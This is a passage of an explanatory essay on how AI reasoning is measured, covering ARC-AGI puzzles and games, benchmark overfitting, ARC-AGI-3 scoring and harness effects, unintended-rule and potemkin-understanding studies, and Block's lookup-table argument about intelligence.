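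This doesn't confirm that AI reasoning depends on knowledge, although Vahdati and colleagues say it does. Systems that began with random weights did worse, scoring 8% (Tiny Recursive Model) and 4% (CompressARC), but they were also hundreds or thousands of times smaller than NVARC's model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of size.

### How generated puzzles cover the possibilities

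A private test set does not prevent developers from training on puzzles of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to produce them in bulk:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeat the process.

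An ARC answer is either exactly right or wrong, so it is easy to check. If each invented puzzle comes with a short program that turns its input grids into its output grids, the checker only has to run that program and compare the cells. No person needs to look at the puzzles, so the process can produce millions of them.

A model can be trained on rules very similar to a private puzzle's rule without being trained on the puzzle itself. Suppose every rule consists of three steps, each from a library of 100 operations, so that there are a million possible rules. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 random ones, the chance that they include the exact rule of a given private puzzle is only about 1%. But 297 other rules differ from that rule in a single step, and the chance that the training included the rule or at least one of these is about 95%.

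With four-step rules, a test puzzle has only about a 4% chance of having a close relative among the same 10,000 training puzzles, but a million training puzzles raise that chance to 98%. Longer rules therefore protect a test against systems trained on a modest number of puzzles, but not against those trained on millions of generated ones.

The calculation assumes that the generator has every operation the private puzzles use. If a private puzzle depends on an idea missing from the library, generating more puzzles will not supply it. The private sets of the first two versions were vulnerable to this approach because they closely resembled the public sets, which anyone could study to see which ideas came up.

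### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think seems to have learned ARC's format well. ARC's files store each colour as a digit, and by convention 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-2 using grids of digits and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's written reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

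The model is unlikely to have guessed correctly by luck. If it had matched ten colours to ten digits at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both of these right, and it had not been told that the digits stood for colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model. They call the resulting problem knowledge overfitting and say they can't determine whether it was accidental or intentional.

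The code appears in public material about ARC, so a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages without practising on millions of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe such familiarity helps models solve the puzzles but acknowledge that they can't measure how much.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose very fast. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of 24 points. Vahdati and colleagues saw similar drops in every kind of system and inferred a fundamental weakness in combining several steps. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% in July, a drop of 7 points, which weakens that inference.

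Small systems then reached high scores too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in that year's competition, and the best reached 91.25%. The winners state in their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), that their system used open-source AI and ran without internet access, so it could not have looked anything up or queried a larger commercial model. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore no longer useful as a barrier. The high scores could have come from better reasoning, more practice or any mixture of the two.

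### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The foundation changed the format completely for ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A model's instructions tell it only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to send a move. It has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to achieve it.

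The puzzles' examples contained all the information the solver needed, but in the games the player has to obtain it by acting, and a badly chosen experiment wastes moves. Each game opens with an easy level that introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine these with new ones.

The rules on priors are stricter than before. The designers excluded language and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid any similarity to existing video games. They also considered two of their own games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

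This check is fairly lenient. Suppose two games each take a 1,000-line program to solve. The check rejects the pair only if a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, so that the second game adds nothing. If the joint program needed 1,200 lines, the pair would pass, although the second game adds only 200 lines of new logic. The check catches near-copies, but detecting subtler overlap depends on the designers' judgement.

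Another set of checks deals with luck. In a 2025 trial with six games, the winning agent learned which actions changed the picture and then kept trying them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the agent made about 256,000 moves and scored 12.58%. ARC Prize concluded that some games were too easy to beat by brute force. For the full test, it required that a program making a million random moves not beat any level after the first.

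### Two kinds of overfitting

The foundation names two ways a high score on the games could mislead. *Task-specific overfitting* occurs when people build an agent using knowledge of particular games and then test it on those same games. The extreme case is the harness that replays recorded human moves. *Domain-specific overfitting* occurs when people train an agent on many similar games or write suitable strategies into its harness.

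Hidden games guard against task-specific overfitting. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses these to test commercial models through the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used in the competition. In ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and also different from them, to make domain-specific preparation less useful. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics with little overlap. Some outside evidence suggests that this worked. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one prize-winning competitor found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones. The team in first place at that stage found that hand-made tools made its model worse.

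Domain-specific overfitting is still possible. A company could generate thousands of games that are more varied than the 25 public ones, and some would probably share mechanics with the hidden set. To counter this, the foundation puts only general-purpose models on its official leaderboard and excludes systems specially prepared for the test. It can recognise a custom harness by reading the code, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

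### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent on how few actions it needs, as well as on whether it wins. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then:

level score = (h / a)²

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, which penalises agents that win by trying everything. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions where people need 10 would score 1%. However, official runs stop at five times the human count to save money, so the second agent would be stopped after 50 actions and score nothing. An agent can earn a little extra for beating the human baseline, but the ratio is capped at 1.15.

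Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%.

The action count roughly measures what Chollet calls experience, since each action gives the player new information about the game. It leaves out thinking time, computing power and anything the model simulates internally or in code. It also leaves out priors, so an agent that starts with knowledge of how such games work can score higher than one that has to learn everything during play.

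The human baseline also needs careful interpretation. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for AI. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two completed it. So each game can be solved by some people, but most people can't solve all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline for each level at launch was the second-best player's result. The foundation later switched to a middle-ranking player among those who finished the level, so people who failed still don't count towards the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

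### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games, in rough order of publication during 2026. Under the standard harness, every model plays with the same simple software. The provider's harness uses memory features that the model's developer offers to its customers.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch in March | 0.50% | – |
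| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores at launch were very low, even given the harsh scoring formula. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using twice as many actions as people, would have scored 1.7%.

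The foundation studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a symbol-matching game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted moves as a result. Knowledge from training hurt the models here, just as prior knowledge hurt the people who ran straight to the princess.

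Sometimes a model won a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, which worked only because the level was forgiving. This shortcut failed on the next level, where the player has to push shapes into matching places. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Models then improved quickly. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra did so in September. With the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize writes that it had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even when it won. Instead, the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently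 as a person.

### What the harness changes

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, mostly because the two harnesses let the model retain different information. According to OpenAI's description in July, the foundation's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest parts of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 grids, fewer than the number of actions some single levels take. The provider's harness keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

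Astra's results at different reasoning settings, which let developers choose how much the model reasons before each action, support this explanation. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the highest. In the provider's harness, it scored 96.7% with the setting at "none". Extra reasoning helps a lot if the model has to rebuild its understanding of the whole game for each move, but it has much less to work out if it can keep that understanding.

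ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because the foundation believes a truly general AI should be able to manage with visible notes alone. The comparison is useful, but people played the games with their memories intact. The 99.9% score is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since the 62.7% also measures how well the model writes notes to itself.

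Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

### How to read Astra's result

In March, before any model had done well on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. When the improvement came, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation called the improvement a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way and have fixed goals, unlike most problems in the world.

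Astra may still have practised on similar games, since OpenAI trained it after the format became public. ARC Prize's analysis does not address this possibility, and the score can't rule it out, because the action count doesn't measure what a model learned beforehand.

People have asked the same question about Claude Opus 5, and the evidence is better in that case. The Decoder reports tests on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

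Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, but says Witness can't identify what data Anthropic used. Two games are also a small sample. The foundation attributed the rise in Opus 5's score to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many different games may be one way a model learns to explore and draw conclusions.

Astra is very unlikely to have overfitted to the specific tasks, because the games were hidden. Its recorded notes also show it working out the details of individual games. For one game, it used its own shorthand to list the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or shorten them. Such notes are good evidence that it was building a model of the game it was playing, though they give no evidence about where it learned to do so.

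The most reasonable reading is that Astra can learn new games of this general kind as efficiently as people, though it is unknown how far this ability extends beyond them. Even if Astra had practised on lookalikes, it would have done something the Atari agents could not, because the hidden games have different mechanics and goals from the public ones. It would then resemble DeepMind's AdA, which learned how to explore unfamiliar tasks but only within one designed world. A test like Witness, made by outsiders in a different style, could help show whether Astra's ability is similarly limited.

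Neither the later models nor the competition entries settle the matter. The later models' developers had even longer to study the format. Faisal reports that the winning competition system scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, but its makers built it for these games, so the score may reflect domain-specific overfitting.

The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. If the format is really new, the most informative scores will come from models that finished training before it was published. Later models may do better because they reason better or because they have practised the format, and the foundation will again have difficulty telling which.

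## Do systems that pass these tests use the rule the test intended?

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a solver gets credit for producing the correct grid, whether it used the rule the designer had in mind or another rule that happens to give the same grid. High scores therefore don't show whether a system has grasped ideas such as "inside" and "outside".

Systems can score well on RAVEN, an older set of puzzles, without using the intended rule. RAVEN has 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in the style of an IQ test. Each shows a three-by-three array of shapes with one missing and offers eight candidates for the gap. The generator made the wrong candidates by changing attributes of the correct one, so a solver could find the answer by picking the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell,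 2022) describes networks that trained only on the candidates and scored above 90%, while people who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84%.

Odouard and Mitchell also tested two networks that evaluated each candidate separately and so could not use this trick. On new hand-made puzzles about sameness, a concept that was in both networks' training data, one network's accuracy fell from 89% to 62% and the other's from 73% to 49%.

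### Testing a concept in many forms

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, applied the same idea to ARC. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. A solver might get one counting puzzle right without counting, but it is unlikely to solve ten varied ones that way.

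The puzzles are easy by design. With three guesses per grid, people got between 83% and 97% right, depending on the concept. GPT-4 got between 3% and 33%.

### Asking for the rule

By 2025, reasoning models could match people on these puzzles. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three of them to state the rule as well as produce the grid, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The models received the grids as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and had one attempt at each answer. The team compared the models' rules with rules people had written during the 2023 study.

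Team members sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule uses the concept the designer had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. One person and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote almost exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fits every example, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude listed the rarest colours in numerical order and took the second one, which happened to be correct.

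The table shows the results when models received text and could run Python code. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Incorrect rule (%) | Missing or unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
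| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of people's rules were missing or too vague to classify. Excluding those raises it to 9%. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26%, though it seems more likely that people described the right rule carelessly.

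o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule in 55% of cases. People did so in at least 54%, or about 67% if their unclear rules were right as often as their clear ones. By this stricter standard, o3 loses its small lead and people are probably ahead, but o3 still seems to have found the intended idea in most of the puzzles it solved.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures rather than digits, the grid score instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. o3 produced 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often misread a grid's dimensions or put an object slightly out of place, so its grid could be wrong even when it had found the rule.

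People had seen pictures too, so they could not have exploited the colour numbers even if they had wanted to. Nobody has tested how they would do with digits. But the digits aren't the whole explanation, because 30% of o3's correct grids in the picture version also came with an unintended or incorrect rule. (The model could still use code to turn a picture into numbers.)

It is also hard to know whether a model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that o3's grid matched its stated rule in 98% of the text cases. A match suggests the model used that rule if the grid is wrong in just the way the rule predicts, but when two rules lead to the same grid, a match can't show which one produced it. Classifying the rules also involves judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of the rules in a sample. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell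 into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe a model's general tendencies better than its grasp of any one puzzle.

### Several rules for the same examples

When a puzzle gives only a few examples, an unintended rule can fit all of them by coincidence. In one puzzle from the study, the solver must find the out-of-place colour. o3 chose the colour with the larger number, which worked in both examples. If the designer picks colours at random, then half the time the out-of-place colour will have the larger number in both examples or the smaller number in both. With ten examples, such a coincidence would happen once in 512 puzzles. A puzzle has many features that could match the answer by chance, so with only two or three examples, some of them often will.

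Sometimes even the designer's intended rule is unclear. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) shows a puzzle in which blue lines extend across the grid and a red box may turn blue. The rule could plausibly be that the box changes only if a line goes through it, or that it changes whenever a line touches it.

The usual advice is to choose the simplest rule, and language models tend to do so. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple and a complex logical function, and the model's next answer followed the simple one. However, simplicity depends on the language used to describe the rules, as it did in Chollet's formula, so *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the choice of language as an assumption. "Take the largest number" is a very short rule for someone reading digits but makes no sense to someone looking at colours, because green isn't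 larger than red. A model that reads digits may therefore be choosing the rule that is simplest in its own format.

Beger and colleagues do not call every unintended rule a mistake, and it would be unfair to do so, because the examples alone cannot refute a rule that fits all of them. But ARC is meant to require only Core Knowledge, and a solver with those priors would have little reason to use the numbers assigned to the colours. Anyone who knows that these numbers are arbitrary should also expect a rule based on them to fail eventually.

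### Potemkin understanding

Another way to test whether a system has grasped an idea is to have it use the idea in several ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that exams can test people with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get nearly every question about haiku wrong, so even a short exam will reveal the error.

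The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. A person who judges every example in the keystone correctly must judge all other examples correctly too. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it judges every example in the keystone correctly but misjudges others. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades.

The team used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even after a correct definition they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing examples and 40% of those that involved editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. The paper also gives a 55% failure rate for recognising examples, but on a scale where guessing counts as 100%, so the actual error rate was about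 28%.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The objection is strong because the paper's argument depends on people rarely doing this, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison. The experiment still shows that a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

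### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought this approach to ARC puzzles. They used 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and gave each model five tasks besides the ordinary one:

- define the rule by writing a program that carries it out, which the team checked on about 300 examples;
- classify five new pairs of grids according to whether they follow the rule, with no mistakes;
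- generate a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that someone has corrupted;
- invert the rule, by finding a first grid that would lead to a given second grid.

Each puzzle has a program that applies the intended rule to any grid, so a computer can check all the answers. The team also made 50 new puzzles by hand. In the table, "all five" means the model passed every additional task for a puzzle.

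| Model | Public puzzles: ordinary task (%) | Public puzzles: all five (%) | All five if independent (%) | New puzzles: ordinary task (%) | New puzzles: all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |

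On the public puzzles, the rate of passing all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the rate of passing the ordinary one. Much of that drop comes from requiring five passes at once. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The classification task adds to the drop because it already combines five judgements. A model that gets 95% of single judgements right would get all five right only 77% of the time.

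To allow for this, Beger, Yi and Mitchell multiplied each model's five separate pass rates to get the "if independent" column. Every model did better than its figure in that column, mainly because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in all five forms. The five results are therefore related, but the comparison doesn't show whether a model that fails is missing part of the rule or is just unreliable.

A second, more direct check was to retest GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Giving it five different tasks once each exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while giving it a single task five times did so 20.2% of the time. Varying the task therefore exposes slightly more failures than repeating it, but repetition alone would have exposed most of them. Without the generation task, which gave erratic results, the two figures were nearly the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

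The paper's best evidence for potemkin understanding comes from cases in which a model's own program was correct on the puzzle's examples and test grid. When the model then got another task wrong, its program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. The paper emphasises this figure, but a correct program will seldom agree with a wrong answer, so the models' error rates are more informative. The paper's counts show that these models misjudged 7% of the pairs they classified, and failed 16% of their attempts to generate a pair and 10% of their attempts to invert the rule. On the new puzzles, these rates were 19%, 40% and 30%.

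So models that could write down the rule usually applied it correctly on familiar puzzles, but much less reliably on new ones. Because each task took place in a separate conversation, a model could not consult the program it had written. An agent that kept its program and ran it would avoid many of these errors.

The team has no human scores to compare with the models' scores of 1% to 8% on new puzzles. It kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than the puzzle's author could solve it, but nobody attempted all five tasks under test conditions. A pair of grids marked wrong may also fit another reasonable rule. Most of the models ran at low reasoning settings, and reasoning can greatly affect scores. Without extended reasoning, Claude's score for all five tasks on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%.

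The additional tasks provide information that the ordinary score does not. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score on the public puzzles, yet it passed all five tasks about as often as Claude, whose ordinary score was 24 points higher. Some models may be more familiar with the ordinary question.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

The original ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle and has been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator that makes puzzles by combining layouts, ways of selecting objects and operations on those objects. The generator produced ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. People checked every puzzle and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

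The tests covered only models that anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of the puzzles, so it does seem to have mastered some of them. At least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles, so most of the failures were on solvable puzzles.

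The scores don't show whether a model that solves six grids out of ten has found a rule that works only on some of them, or knows the right rule but makes mistakes when drawing the answer. Even a model that knew every rule and drew 95% of the grids correctly would get all ten right for only 60% of the puzzles.

An experiment with a much smaller network suggests that ambiguous examples cause at least some of the trouble. VARC, which has 18 million parameters, was trained only on examples from these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3%, more than any language model given three. The additional examples rule out accidental patterns, but they also give the network more training data.

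### What the models represent

A model can represent something useful about a puzzle without applying it consistently. To look for such representations, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read each puzzle's three examples. They compared puzzles in threes. Suppose puzzles A and B both involve recolouring objects and puzzle C involves moving them. If the model represents operations, its state for A should usually be closer to its state for B than to its state for C. By chance, this would happen half the time.

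In the early layers of the network, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, the operation mattered most, and puzzles with the same operation were closer in 73.4% of comparisons. The figure for ConceptARC's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", was 64.5%. Among puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations was still 71.6%, so visual similarity is not the main reason for the grouping.

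The model therefore seems to have learned abstractions such as recolouring, removing and moving, which apply across puzzles with very different rules. These abstractions are real but more superficial than the concepts the test targets. The evidence is only correlational so far, because nobody has altered these states to see whether the model's answers change. Nanda and colleagues did this with the frequencies in their modular addition network.

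### Do unintended rules lead to failure?

In Beger and colleagues' results with text input, o3 produced the correct grid in about 96% of cases when it stated the intended rule, and in about 55% when its rule fitted the examples in an unintended way. Gemini's figures were nearly the same. Rules that fitted the examples equally well therefore had very different success rates on the next grid. Part of the difference may arise because harder puzzles lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids.

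The same team also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its accuracy fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The team attributes the drop to overfitting to the usual digits, which fits Gemini 3's familiarity with ARC's colour code. Long strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, so it can't have depended entirely on the digits.

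Even a system that represents the right kind of rule can fail to apply it beyond a limited range. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, studied VARC, a network that stores what it has learned about each puzzle as a list of 512 numbers. For new puzzles, they adjusted only this list. In a set of artificial puzzles with 15 known rules, a simple classifier could identify the rule from the list every time. The network could handle new rules that lay between those it had trained on, but not rules beyond them. By analogy, a network trained to move objects by one cell and by five could move them by three cells but not by seven.

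An unintended rule from a reasoning model is less permanent than a shortcut in an image classifier. A network that has learned to detect grass will apply the same rule to every photograph, whereas o3 wrote a new rule for each puzzle and often a different one when it tried again. Failures are therefore most likely when a model has to act on a few examples and cannot test its rule. More examples would help, and so would feedback, which a player of ARC-AGI-3 gets after every move. None of these studies included the models that nearly mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it is not known how often those models rely on unintended rules.

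## Does it matter for intelligence how a system succeeds?

Two solvers can produce the same correct ARC grids by different rules. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that one of them might have no intelligence, even if both gave equally good answers to everything. Many people would instead call them equally intelligent.

### A machine that looks up every reply

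Block started from a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool, so Block replaced their verdict with a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, and then described a machine that meets it.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is huge but finite. Suppose a team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

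1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a position he calls psychologism.

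He supports this with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way. Both games contain brilliant chess, but they are not evidence that Jones is clever.

One objection is that this reasoning would credit every machine's intelligence to its makers. Block answers that if programmers give a machine general methods of learning and problem-solving, whatever it works out with them is its own achievement. In the lookup machine, some programmer thought of every joke it makes. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident. So his complaint is that the machine's processing is too simple, though he admits he can't say much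 about what richer processing involves.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose scientists wrote a program that accurately modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could work out the program's reply to every possible input and store the replies in a table. That table would be an optimised version of the program. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the program should grant them to the table too.

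In a simpler case, one program squares a number by multiplying it by itself, and another looks up the answer in a stored list of the squares of 1 to 100. Both give the same answers up to 100, but only the first can square larger numbers. Block could say that the multiplying took place when someone made the list, and that looking up an answer is a different activity. McDermott could say that the difference doesn't matter until somebody asks for the square of 101. An hour-long test of Block's own machine could not settle this, because he stipulated that it never runs out of replies within the hour.

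### Why nobody could build it

Block roughly estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this size doesn't matter because his target is a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

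According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot answered that Turing was not offering a definition. If Turing meant only that anything passing the test in the actual world can think, an impossible machine is not a counterexample.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how long a lookup machine could keep up a conversation. English carries about one bit of information per character. At five characters a word and 200 words a minute, a conversation carries about 17 bits a second, so each additional second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. Shieber estimated that the universe could store 10¹²⁰ bits, then generously raised this to 10²⁰⁰. Even a table that big would run out after about 670 bits, or less than a minute of conversation.

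The later calculations in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) give a limit of about 37 seconds of conversation for a store the size of the universe. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. Because signals take time to cross a large store, the practical limit falls to 27 seconds. For a store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, it is under six seconds.

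Block had anticipated the suggestion that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth. He wrote that anyone who adds this condition concedes that the internal process matters. He was right, but Shieber shows that a conversation can provide evidence about that process. Any physical system that keeps replying sensibly for several minutes, whatever the judge asks, must be using a more efficient method than looking up whole conversations.

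*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the possibility that no method of holding a conversation is much more efficient than a lookup table of possible conversations, in which case no computer could ever hold a long one. It reports no compelling evidence for this, and language models running in ordinary data centres can now hold long conversations.

Shieber's argument requires the judge's remarks to be a random sample of everything a judge could type. If a system can reply sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks, its chance of handling more than three quarters of a random sample of 1,000 is below about 1 in 10²⁷. But real judges and examiners ask what people usually ask rather than choosing at random, and the usual questions are also the ones a system is most likely to have stored answers to.

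The argument also leaves open any system that is not a complete table. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could store an estimated 29 billion bits. Even if each reply took one bit, a complete table of that size would cover only about 35 bits of conversation, or seven words. The model is clearly not such a table, but it could still combine stored passages with rules of thumb, as small language models do in arithmetic. Block thought a mixture like this might be feasible. He imagined a machine with a modest store of conversations and tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words.

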